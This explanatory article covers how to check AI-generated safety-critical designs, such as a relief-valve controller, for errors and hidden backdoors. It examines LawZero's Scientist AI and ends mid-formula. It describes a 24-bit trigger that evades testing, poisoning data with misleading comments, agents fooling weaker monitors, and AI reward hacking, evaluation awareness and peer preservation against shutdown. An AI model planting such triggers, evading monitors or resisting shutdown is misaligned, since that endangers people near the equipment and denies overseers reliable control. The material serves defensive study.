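# Verifying AI-generated designs for safety-critical systems and detecting hidden backdoors

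## What has to be checked, and what can be hidden in a design

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and boiler safety valves. Engineers check the design before such a system runs, and in many industries a regulator must approve it. AI systems now produce some of these designs. Engineers must decide whether to build a design they did not write, which may contain mistakes or a function that someone deliberately hid. The methods for checking these designs come mostly from software verification, hardware security and safety engineering, which developed around human designers.

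Much of this software runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors, pumps and valves. PLCs run safety-critical programs in nuclear power stations, water treatment plants, chemical refineries and railway signalling, according to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a paper on a tool for verifying PLC programs. AI-generated code has already reached equipment of this kind. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* (2026) reports a survey by RunSafe, a security company, in which 83% of respondents had put such code into production, at least in limited cases, and 96% were confident that they could find the vulnerabilities in it with existing tools. The survey did not measure how well they found them in practice.

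### Who proposes, who checks and who decides

An adviser is an AI system that proposes designs and answers questions but takes no actions in the world. A checker accepts or rejects the adviser's proposals, and can be a person, a test suite, a proof tool, another AI system, or some combination. Somebody else usually decides whether to build the design. In civil aviation, engineers write the requirements, trace every function of the software to one of them, and test that the software meets each one. The regulator then approves or refuses the software, as Military + Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes.

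*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) breaks the traditional process into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and show that these requirements deal with all the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, implement it and verify the implementation, and assemble an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An adviser could draft material for any of these steps, but the more steps it drafts, the fewer come from an independent source.

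A design may be program code, a circuit, a trained neural network or a physical plan such as the drawings for a pressure vessel. Code and circuits have an exact meaning that tools can analyse. A trained network is also exact arithmetic, but its behaviour comes from numbers set in training, and none of its parts has to correspond to a requirement. For a physical plan, the checker often depends on a simulator, which only approximates how the built object would behave.

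*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that a design is good if it passes verification tools that engineers built and assured in the traditional way, regardless of where the design came from. The paper adds that a design can be too original for the tools to handle, as a laterally asymmetric airplane might be for an aerodynamic simulator. The origin also matters when the source may be hostile and the check only samples cases, because such a check works less well against a malicious author than a careless one. A check that covers every case works equally well against both.

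### A relief valve

The controller for a relief valve illustrates most of the difficulties. The valve protects a pressure vessel by letting out gas or steam before the vessel bursts. The controller reads the pressure every 10 milliseconds and must open the valve after five consecutive readings above a limit. Requiring five readings prevents a single noisy one from opening the valve, but it also causes a short delay. If the pressure crosses the limit just after a reading, the fifth high reading comes about 50 milliseconds later. The controller also has a maintenance port, a connection that technicians use to service it.

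A correct program needs little more than a counter. The program adds one to the counter for each reading above the limit, resets it to zero at any other reading, and opens the valve when the count reaches five.

The flawed version has one more condition, which compares the sensor data with a fixed 24-bit pattern. When that pattern appears, the valve stays shut, however high the pressure is. The two versions behave identically on the other 16,777,215 of the 2²⁴ possible values.

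### Errors, omissions and backdoors

An honest error is unintentional. The valve program might fail to reset its counter, or might open the valve at the sixth reading. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more typical case from a simulated factory. An AI-written program commanded a gripper to close, waited for a fixed time and then raised the lift. The commands were in the right order, but the task allowed the gripper to take longer than the fixed wait. When it did, the lift rose without the workpiece.

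Such errors are common in complicated tasks. Kim and colleagues ran AI-written control programs for 100 tasks in simulation and recorded task success and safety violations separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. On hard motion-control tasks, 65% of its runs broke a safety constraint. The model had one attempt per program, without tools or feedback.

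An omission is a protection that the design needed but the adviser left out, intentionally or not. Suppose the pressure sensor fails and reports a constant low value. The counter never moves and the valve never opens, even though every line of the program is correct. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved a similar omission. The plane's MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and according to Bloomfield and Rushby's account of the eight steps, nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in that sensor. A reviewer who reads the code for mistakes will not find an omission, because finding one requires a list of what the design should contain.

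A backdoor is a deliberately hidden function that changes a design's behaviour when a trigger occurs. In the valve, the trigger is the 24-bit pattern. Real controllers are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems* (Govil, Agrawal and Tippenhauer, 2017) describes malicious code written in ordinary PLC languages such as ladder logic. This code can wait for a trigger signal, and it can replace true sensor readings with false ones. The Stuxnet worm did something similar when it sabotaged centrifuges through their controllers (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*).

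Dantas and colleagues consider human attackers, either insiders or intruders who have got into an engineering workstation or the supply chain. A design could also be compromised through an AI adviser, because someone may have tampered with its training or it may have aims of its own. A non-agentic adviser, one that does not choose its outputs to bring about an outcome it prefers, would remove the second risk but would still make errors.

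The code alone may not show whether a flaw is an honest error or a backdoor. Suppose the sensor sends a fixed 24-bit code when it loses power, and a programmer decides that the valve should stay shut in response. That would be a serious but honest error, and the resulting program could match the backdoored one line for line.

### Why tests made for accidents miss backdoors

In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham compare designing cryptographic protocols, where an opponent can alter messages at will, to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Ordinary engineering deals with what they call Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident.

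If testers draw their inputs from the conditions the system will meet in service, an accidental fault that would often cause trouble in service will probably also cause some in testing. Someone who plants a fault can choose a trigger that the tests are unlikely to contain (random testing would have to hit one value in nearly 17 million) and then arrange for it to occur later. Another standard defence is duplication, in which three identical controllers vote on each decision. This protects well against a random hardware failure in one of them, but if all three run the backdoored program and receive the same data, they will all vote to keep the valve shut.

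Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of a design made to cheat its test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. The software recognised a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

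Volkswagen's software produced excess emissions on every ordinary drive, so anyone who measured the exhaust on the road could see the difference. The backdoored valve would be harder to catch because it works properly in the test and in years of ordinary service. Dantas and colleagues make the same point about logic bombs in PLC programs, which pass commissioning tests and short simulations because attackers choose triggers that stay inactive in normal operation.

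### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a design meets its specification, a precise statement of what the design must do and must never do. Validation checks whether that specification is the right one.

For the valve, a first specification might require the controller to command the valve to open whenever the last five readings all exceed the limit. The backdoored program breaks this rule, and verification that covers every possible input will expose it. The program without protection against a dead sensor satisfies the rule, since the false readings never exceed the limit. So does a program that lets anyone at the maintenance port set the limit far too high. Verification against this specification will miss both flaws because the specification doesn't rule them out.

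In their report on the dependability perspective, Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification further. Engineers must show that the specification meets the requirements (intent), that the implementation meets the specification (correctness), and that any part of the implementation that no requirement explains has no unacceptable effect (innocuity). In their harmless example of such a part, a program needs a few trigonometric functions and its developers install the whole library. Checking innocuity should also expose a backdoor, since no requirement for the valve includes a 24-bit pattern. An attacker would naturally invent such a requirement, for instance by labelling the comparison as a check for a disconnected sensor.

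Bloomfield and Rushby report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis (examining code without running it) and testing. They trace all the failures to the validation of requirements. This is strong evidence about software whose developers wanted it to work, but it is much weaker for software deliberately written to fail under chosen conditions.

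A single misunderstanding by an adviser can also spoil both activities. Agents4PLC, one of the workflows that Kim and colleagues tested, generates both a control program and the properties to check it against. In one task, the program had to place a workpiece on a receiver. It waited for confirmation of receipt before releasing the workpiece, but the receiver in the plant could confirm receipt only after the release. The properties contained the same misreading, so the program passed its checks and then stalled. A specification from a different source might have exposed the mistake.

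### Finding an answer and checking one

The checker has one advantage, since someone else has already come up with the design. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Problems whose solutions are short and quick to check belong to a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. Much design work is also easier to check than to do. The adviser may search through an enormous number of circuits for one that is small and fast enough, while the checker only has to count the gates and measure the delay of the one it receives.

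A single sequence of readings that makes the flawed valve stay shut is enough to show that it is dangerous. To show that a valve is safe, the checker must establish that no such sequence exists, and there may be no short proof to examine. This can give the advantage to an attacker, who has to choose only one pattern. The difficulty is already severe for small neural networks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs, a common and very simple processing unit, is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast in every case as they grow.

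Checking becomes easier if the adviser must supply a proof of safety along with the design. The adviser then has to find the proof, and a small program can check it step by step.

### What no general procedure can decide

Rice's theorem limits what checking can establish. It says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioral property. This holds for any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks.

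The valve example shows why no procedure can correctly judge the safety of every controller. For any program P, we can write a controller that works correctly while running P in the background, one step per reading, but keeps the valve shut for good once P finishes. This controller is safe exactly when P never finishes. A procedure that could judge every controller could therefore also determine, for every P, whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same result using a program that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier concluded.

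Several papers apply the theorem to AI systems themselves. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier can certify the behaviour of a fully general AI over all inputs. It also notes that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states. The conclusion is less discouraging for a design that an adviser hands over, because the engineers need to judge the valve controller, which is far simpler than the adviser, and they are free to reject any controller that runs an arbitrary program in the background.

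Melo and colleagues point out that if a program always halts and takes inputs of a fixed size, a checker can in principle try every input. Suppose the valve program can store only its count, from zero to five, and the latest 24 bits of sensor data. That makes 6 × 16,777,216 combinations, about 100 million, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. If the trigger were 64 bits long, the problem would still be decidable, but trying every value at a billion a second would take more than 500 years.

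Proof tools avoid much of the counting by reasoning about whole sets of inputs at once. Some cover only a limited number of cycles and, as *ESBMC-PLC+* notes, cannot prove safety for all future ones. A thousand cycles of the valve controller last ten seconds, so a proof covering only those cycles would miss a backdoor that waits an hour. A technique called k-induction can cover all cycles by showing that the property holds for the first k, and that whenever it holds for k cycles in a row, it also holds for the next.

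Dantas and colleagues used both kinds of reasoning to look for hidden logic in PLC programs. Their method found all 30 malicious programs in a public collection and recovered every trigger. On a larger collection it found 149 of 150, with no false alarms. The method catches only hidden logic that breaks a stated property or keeps the program from finishing its cycle. When a later version of the larger collection included endless loops with nonlinear arithmetic, such as repeatedly squaring a number, the solver ran out of time and detection fell to 49%.

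## Whether an AI that only gives advice can be trusted to propose designs

Ordinary tests are much more informative when nobody is trying to defeat them. If engineers knew that an AI adviser had no aims of its own, they would not have to search its designs for backdoors serving such aims, though they would still have to look for mistakes, omissions and tampering by people. In July 2026 LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published a mathematical argument that developers could train such an AI.

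### From oracle AI to Scientist AI

An oracle AI acts in the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle, such as confining it to an isolated computer. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle's answers affect the world whenever people act on them, so an oracle with aims of its own could pursue them through, for example, the design of a valve that somebody then builds.

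Training could also make an oracle untrustworthy. In a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that earlier researchers expected developers to train an oracle by rewarding good predictions. Such an oracle could earn more reward by telling a lie that made its later predictions easier, such as one that persuaded people to give it more computing power. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian football player who predicts that Brazil will lose and then makes the prediction correct by throwing the match.

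Bengio also worries about imitation. Language models first learn to predict human text, and he thinks they pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the process. His example is peer preservation, where a model disobeys instructions to protect another AI from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain by rewards, because protecting other AIs has no obvious benefit for the model.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as a safer path than general-purpose agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then gave a formal argument for the central part of Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. LawZero wants to train this predictor so that it is very unlikely to form goals of its own, whereas much of the earlier work on oracles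 tried to contain a superintelligence that already had them.

### How the predictor learns

Before training, software labels every record in the data as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, outputs of executed programs, or proven statements. Everything else is a communication act, which records only that a certain source made a certain statement at a certain time. For example, a test-rig log in which a pressure sensor reads zero after losing power would be a factual observation, while the same information in the manufacturer's data sheet would be a communication act.

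The predictor learns by explaining these records. If someone claims on a web page that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to assign probabilities to unobserved facts that might explain the page, including whether the Earth really is flat. Measurements and other sources fit that hypothesis badly, so a mistaken author is the better explanation. Because the predictor assigns probabilities to the underlying facts, users can later ask it whether something is true as well as what people tend to say about it. A component called the Explainer suggests which unobserved facts are relevant to a question, and the system can show them to the user with the answer.

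The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions, called the prior, once all the data are taken into account. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers approximate the posterior and do not depend on the effects they would have. An honest answer in this sense can still be false if the data are thin or the prior is poor.

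LawZero also requires consequence-invariant training, in which developers score the predictor only on how well its probabilities fit the fixed data. They may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its answers. The predictor can still forecast the consequences of an answer if someone asks.

The rule would change how a company improves a design adviser. If engineers accept some of its valve programs and reject others, the company could add those decisions to the data for a later training run, as records of what the engineers did. But it could not choose the version of the adviser that got the most designs accepted, because that would favour designs that satisfy reviewers, whether or not they are safe.

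The formal definition relies on a symmetry between futures that share the same past and that the prior treats as equally likely. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor the same way as a counterpart with two such futures swapped. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down one step at a time, in a direction influenced by the published forecast. A predictor could steer this number to +5 by forecasting rises below 5 and falls above it. A symmetric predictor could not do this, because it would have to pull equally towards −5, but it could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, since an untrained network will almost certainly lack it, and they acknowledge that the requirement is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour.

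### The guardrail

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, connects the predictor to its users. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a harmful event if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The designers choose the event and can describe it in plain language. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of the event by at least a set amount, the scaffold withholds the answer.

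The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose the predictor estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a vessel bursting if the scaffold withholds a valve design and a 1 in 1,000 chance if the scaffold releases it. Releasing the design raises the odds about tenfold, so the natural log-odds rise by about 2.3. If the threshold is a rise of 1, the scaffold would withhold the design.

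This comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but a plant already running with a faulty valve may need the new design urgently. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is also risky require a separate analysis.

The guardrail uses the same predictor as the original answer, so if the predictor's estimate of harm is too low for a dangerous answer, that answer will get through.

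### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training might produce a predictor that is still some distance from the posterior, and some of these imperfect predictors could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a limit that the designers set for the whole period of use. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

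probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors depend on the loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. Predictors with nearly equal losses form a loss band. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million at every step of training.

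The proof takes only a few lines, because the theorem assumes that training cannot increase the dangerous fraction by more than C_bad. Most of the paper's argument is about why the two factors should be small.

For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm needs many errors that fit together. Their example is a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, where the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose this takes 100 wrongly approved replies per user, and 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The figures are only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

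The case for a small C_bad is that training never rewards harmful outcomes, so only coincidence should push it towards the dangerous predictors. But coincidence may matter more than this suggests because, according to an appendix to the paper, dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

In practice, nobody can calculate either factor directly. Testers could train many networks and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. The paper also offers a weaker result that does not need C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes safe if the posterior's estimates of harm are good enough for the guardrail to work.

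### A valve needs only one wrong answer

Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction because they require either many errors or very large ones. But a single error may be enough for a flawed design to cause harm. If the guardrail approves the valve program with the 24-bit trigger, a manufacturer could install it on thousands of vessels without consulting the predictor again.

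With the chatbot figures, R_shell rises from 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to about 0.01 if 1% of the predictors in a band would make the one error that lets the flawed valve through. If C_bad were 100, the bound would then be 1. The theorem would still be true, but the engineers would learn nothing about their valve from it, because every probability is at most 1.

Engineers could make such an error less likely by asking many questions about the same design. They might ask whether any sensor value keeps the valve shut at high pressure, and what each comparison in the program is for. If a predictor had a 1% chance of error on each of 20 questions, and the errors were independent, the probability of it getting all 20 wrong would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But the errors probably would not be independent, because a predictor that misreads the 24-bit comparison could answer every question wrongly for the same reason. Training penalises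 answers that contradict each other, but these wrong answers might all agree.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) points out that the argument does not cover honest mistakes. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, which can differ from what would really happen. If the data contain nothing about sensors that fail at a constant low reading, even a perfect predictor could rate as safe a controller with no protection against that fault. This gap is serious for engineers because Bloomfield and Rushby found that failures in modern aircraft software came from the requirements.

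The argument also assumes that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect. Suppose an attacker publishes hundreds of valve programs that contain the 24-bit comparison, each with a comment calling it a check for a disconnected sensor. The training data would record only that someone wrote those comments, and the predictor would not have to treat them as true. But if no measurement contradicted the comments, they could still make the comparison look harmless. Bengio and colleagues expect that separating facts from claims will partly protect against poisoned data, but they do not rule out attacks that affect the data as a whole or the software that sorts it.

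### Where the designs would come from

If a predictor only assigns probabilities, something else has to write the valve controller. The theorem does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds built around the predictor.

An ordinary AI agent could write the controller. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which an agentic scaffold proposes deploying a software patch and another layer compares the predictor's forecasts with safety thresholds. The predictor then serves as a checker, and the agent that wrote the design may have its own aims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a separately trained agent could learn to find proposals that the guardrail misjudges, as jailbreaks do with current models. He called the completely adversarial case hopeless because no guardrail is perfect.

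*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the trusted system were about as capable and cost about the same to run. Bengio would probably answer that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also warns that a capable agent can defeat a weaker monitor, so using less computing power for the guardrail may make the system less secure.

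The predictor could also write the program, one word at a time. To show that the predictor loses none of a language model's abilities, Bengio and colleagues argue that users could recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking it how likely each continuation of a text is. A valve program written this way would be a guess at what human programmers would write, including their mistakes.

Alternatively, simple code could generate many candidate programs and keep those that the predictor rates as safe. Engineers could read the search code and confirm that it has no hidden purpose. But a large search will also keep unsafe programs that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. If 990 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe and the predictor wrongly passes 1% of them, about ten unsafe programs will get through, along with at most ten safe ones.

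LawZero's longer-term plan is to train one network both to choose actions and to judge their harm. Bengio says developers could then keep the network from choosing actions where its harm estimates are unreliable, which they cannot do with someone else's agent. He expects the same kind of mathematics to work for this version. The July 2026 paper leaves this version for later, and the problem of a design that needs only one wrong answer would remain.

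### Whether an adviser would stay an adviser

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act, because having a person carry out each piece of advice slows the work down. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

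Design work gives this argument some support. When Kim and colleagues tested AI-written control programs in a simulated factory, the models had one attempt and no feedback. An adviser that could run the simulator might have noticed the lift rising without the workpiece and corrected the program. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to give an adviser tools, and each new tool makes it a little more like an agent. LawZero is working towards an agentic version of Scientist AI, partly because, according to Bengio, the world is demanding agents.

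Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can act without its predictor having goals. Auditable code could run searches or simulations and give the results to the predictor as extra information about the current question, without rewarding the predictor for them. Bengio adds that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty, so it could help choose experiments. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the criticism that nobody can learn causes without acting. Helping to choose experiments also addresses this criticism. The predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. If those records lack an experiment that a new design needs, engineers would have to run it.

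The same post gives a simpler reason not to rely on the theorem. No result about training can stop somebody from adding an agentic scaffold. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor is not. An engineering company could address part of this problem by not connecting the adviser to its plant.

That precaution has limits when the output is a controller. An adviser may take no actions, but the program it writes will open and close a valve for years. A backdoor in that program could endanger people near the vessel even if the adviser was never connected to anything. The distinction between tools and agents matters more during the design process than after the design is built.

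Another objection on LessWrong is that such a system could develop goals nobody intended. A commenter on the forum's page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a powerful system that forms hypotheses about the world will probably form some about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could then arise wherever its model of the world is wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes any long-term plan harder to carry out. They also argue that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the system's explanations or in a pattern of errors that training penalises.

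The paper concedes that a network may represent things that cannot be put into words and so never appear in its explanations. Researchers call the general problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents "eliciting latent knowledge", and the paper solves it only in part. A plausible explanation of the valve's 24-bit comparison would therefore not be enough to clear it.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If an adviser forecasts that a valve will almost never fail, the operator may inspect it less often, which may make failures more likely. The paper's solution is to require a forecast that remains accurate after its own effects are included. When several forecasts meet that condition, the scaffold selects one using explicit, audited criteria, such as lower risk of harm. Someone still has to write those criteria, but engineers can examine them in ways they cannot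 examine the network.

### Whether people can check the answers that matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, makes a broader objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that if a highly capable AI produced an output powerful enough to save the world, people could not check it before using it. Nobody could trace its effects in advance. It would also rely on things that the AI had worked out and its users had not, since otherwise they could have come up with it themselves.

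A relief-valve controller is much easier to check, because a computer can try every combination of stored count and sensor data, no matter how clever the program's author was. Yudkowsky's argument is about plans whose value depends on their effects across the whole world, so it is not an objection to checking such designs.

Proposed designs are harder to trust when their purpose is hard to state exactly. Suppose an adviser proposes a new chemical process along with the controller for its pressure vessel. Engineers could verify the controller and still miss a slow reaction that corrodes the vessel, because nobody knew to mention it in the specification. They could ask a predictor about corrosion, but they would be trusting it on a question they could not settle themselves. The predictor's record on questions with known answers would help only if the new process resembled the processes in those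 questions.

Bengio accepts a version of this difficulty. He told 80,000 Hours that most research on AI that is safe by design needs a mathematical formula for harm, and that writing one is essentially impossible where people and society are involved. The predictor instead uses descriptions in ordinary language. If a description of harm has several reasonable readings, the predictor should become less certain and the guardrail should be more likely to refuse. This could help with the chemical process. For the valve controller, engineers can write the formula, and a proof that the controller avoids harm as the formula defines it would not depend on a probability estimate.

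How much engineers have to trust the adviser therefore depends partly on what they ask it for. Two approaches are meant to work even if the adviser is dishonest. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme, requires a proof of safety with each design. Other proposals restrict designs at random so that the adviser has little room for hidden choices.

### Today's models and the state of Scientist AI

Developers train today's control-program-writing models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its output passes a test or a judge approves it. This training is not consequence-invariant. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it can give a model goals its developers did not choose, and that researchers have both predicted this in theory and seen it in experiments. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour.

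If a design adviser learned to seek reward above all, and the reward came from a test suite, it would favour programs that pass the tests over programs that keep the vessel safe. The same programs often do both, but if no test covered a dead sensor, leaving out protection against one would not lower the adviser's reward. Even strong evidence against reinforcement learning would not show that Bengio's alternative works.

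In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio compared current training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while placing speed detectors along the road. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. He said LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals to show sooner that another way of training avoids reward hacking, in which a system cheats to get its reward and tries to hide the cheating.

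LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate goal was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models, and it had not decided what its eventual product would be. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI.

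No test results for a complete Scientist AI appear to be public. The July paper contains no experiments, and it gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the software that separates facts from claims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the plan is to train a rough first version soon, and that this version would probably not meet all the conditions of the mathematics. LawZero also intends to train small models from scratch and to fine-tune existing language models with the new data and objective, to see whether they become more honest without losing ability. The theorem would not apply to the fine-tuned models, because the predictor it describes does not start from an existing language model.

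## Writing the specification and checking that it says what is meant

The first specification for the relief valve did not cover failed sensors or the maintenance port, so a program could mishandle either and still provably meet the specification.

### From hazards to requirements

Engineers work out what to require through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to its possible causes. Failure mode and effects analysis works forward from the failure of each component to its consequences. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is common in chemical plants, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each flow, pressure or signal.

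A fault tree for the relief valve starts from a burst vessel. The vessel bursts if the pressure rises too far while the valve stays shut. The valve might stay shut because the program ignores high readings, because someone overrides the program through the maintenance port, because a failed sensor reports a low pressure, or because the valve loses power. The first three causes lead to rules for the controller:

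- The opening rule: the controller commands the valve to open after five consecutive readings above the limit.
- The port rule: nothing else, including anything that arrives at the maintenance port, may hold the valve shut.
- The sensor rule: the vessel has a second pressure sensor, and the valve opens if the two sensors differ by more than 0.5 bar for five consecutive readings.

No program can deal with a loss of power, so that requirement goes to the mechanical designers, who can fit a spring that opens the valve when the power fails. Opening the valve can also do harm, because escaping steam may scald someone. A stay-shut rule therefore keeps it closed unless another rule requires it to open.

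### Letting an AI draft the hazard analysis

An adviser could produce such a list in minutes. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start from an AI's draft may find fewer hazards than they would alone. The draft's categories make it harder to think of hazards that do not fit them. Reviewers spend most of their time checking what is on the list, and they doubt any hazard they noticed but the AI did not. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes also shorten the schedule.

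Siddique's model turns each of these effects into a multiplier. In the worked example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. An engineer who reviews the AI's draft can think of only 80% of the possible hazards, has 30% of the effort left for new ones, keeps 70% of the findings that the AI lacks, and has 60% of the usual time. Multiplying these four numbers gives about 0.10, so the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed falls from 85% to about 8.6%. Together they find

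0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

or 68% of the hazards, well below the engineer's 85%. Other ways of working do better in the example. If the engineer lists hazards first and then asks the AI for additions, they find 90%. Three engineers and the AI who work separately and then merge their lists find 88%. An AI that only formats and cross-references the engineer's work leaves the result at 84%.

None of these percentages comes from an experiment. Siddique chose the multipliers as plausible values and acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring them. The comparison also depends on assumptions that differ between ways of working. The 90% figure assumes the engineer has the full time for the first list. If that time is cut by 40%, as in the reviewing case, the formula gives about 67%, which is no better than starting from the AI's draft.

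The 88% figure cannot be compared directly with the 68%, because it assumes three engineers and the 68% assumes one. With one engineer, the formula gives 84%. That is less than the engineer found alone, which cannot be right, because merging in the AI's list does not remove any of the engineer's findings. The paper also states that starting from a draft does no harm once the AI finds 74% of the hazards, but its formula gives a threshold of about 84%.

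Siddique does cite experiments on parts of the problem. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with 758 consultants and found that AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Qi and colleagues had four language models carry out HAZOP studies, and only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Those models are now old. If a current model finds more than 84% of the hazards, the formula implies that reviewing its draft is better than working alone.

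A better reason for engineers to make their own list first is that the AI adviser may be compromised. The model assumes that the AI misses hazards at random, but a compromised adviser would leave out the hazard its backdoor exploits. Engineers who have already written down the maintenance port will notice if the adviser omits it.

### From words to logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common notation for requirements about sequences of events. For the valve, each step in the sequence is one 10-millisecond cycle. G means that a condition holds at every step, X means that it holds at the next step, and F means that it holds now or at some later step. The sign ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

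Let h mean that the current reading is above the limit, and o that the controller commands the valve to open. The opening rule becomes

G((h ∧ Xh ∧ XXh ∧ XXXh ∧ XXXXh) → XXXXo)

At every cycle, if this reading and the next four are all above the limit, the controller must command the valve to open on the fifth. Small errors in the formula change its meaning a lot. Writing Fo ("eventually open") instead of XXXXo ("open four cycles later") would allow the valve to open a year later. Writing only o would require it to open on the first of the five high readings, so the controller could comply only by reacting to every noisy reading.

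The definitions of the letters matter as much as the formula. If h compares the reading with a limit stored in the controller's memory, someone at the maintenance port could raise that limit to 500 bar, and h would never be true. If o describes the controller's command, someone could block the signal between the controller and the valve without breaking the rule.

The port rule closes both gaps. Suppose the hazard analysis sets the highest safe limit at 12 bar. Let q mean that the current reading is above 12 bar, and v that the signal reaching the valve is "open". Then the rule is

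G((q ∧ Xq ∧ XXq ∧ XXXq ∧ XXXXq) → XXXXv)

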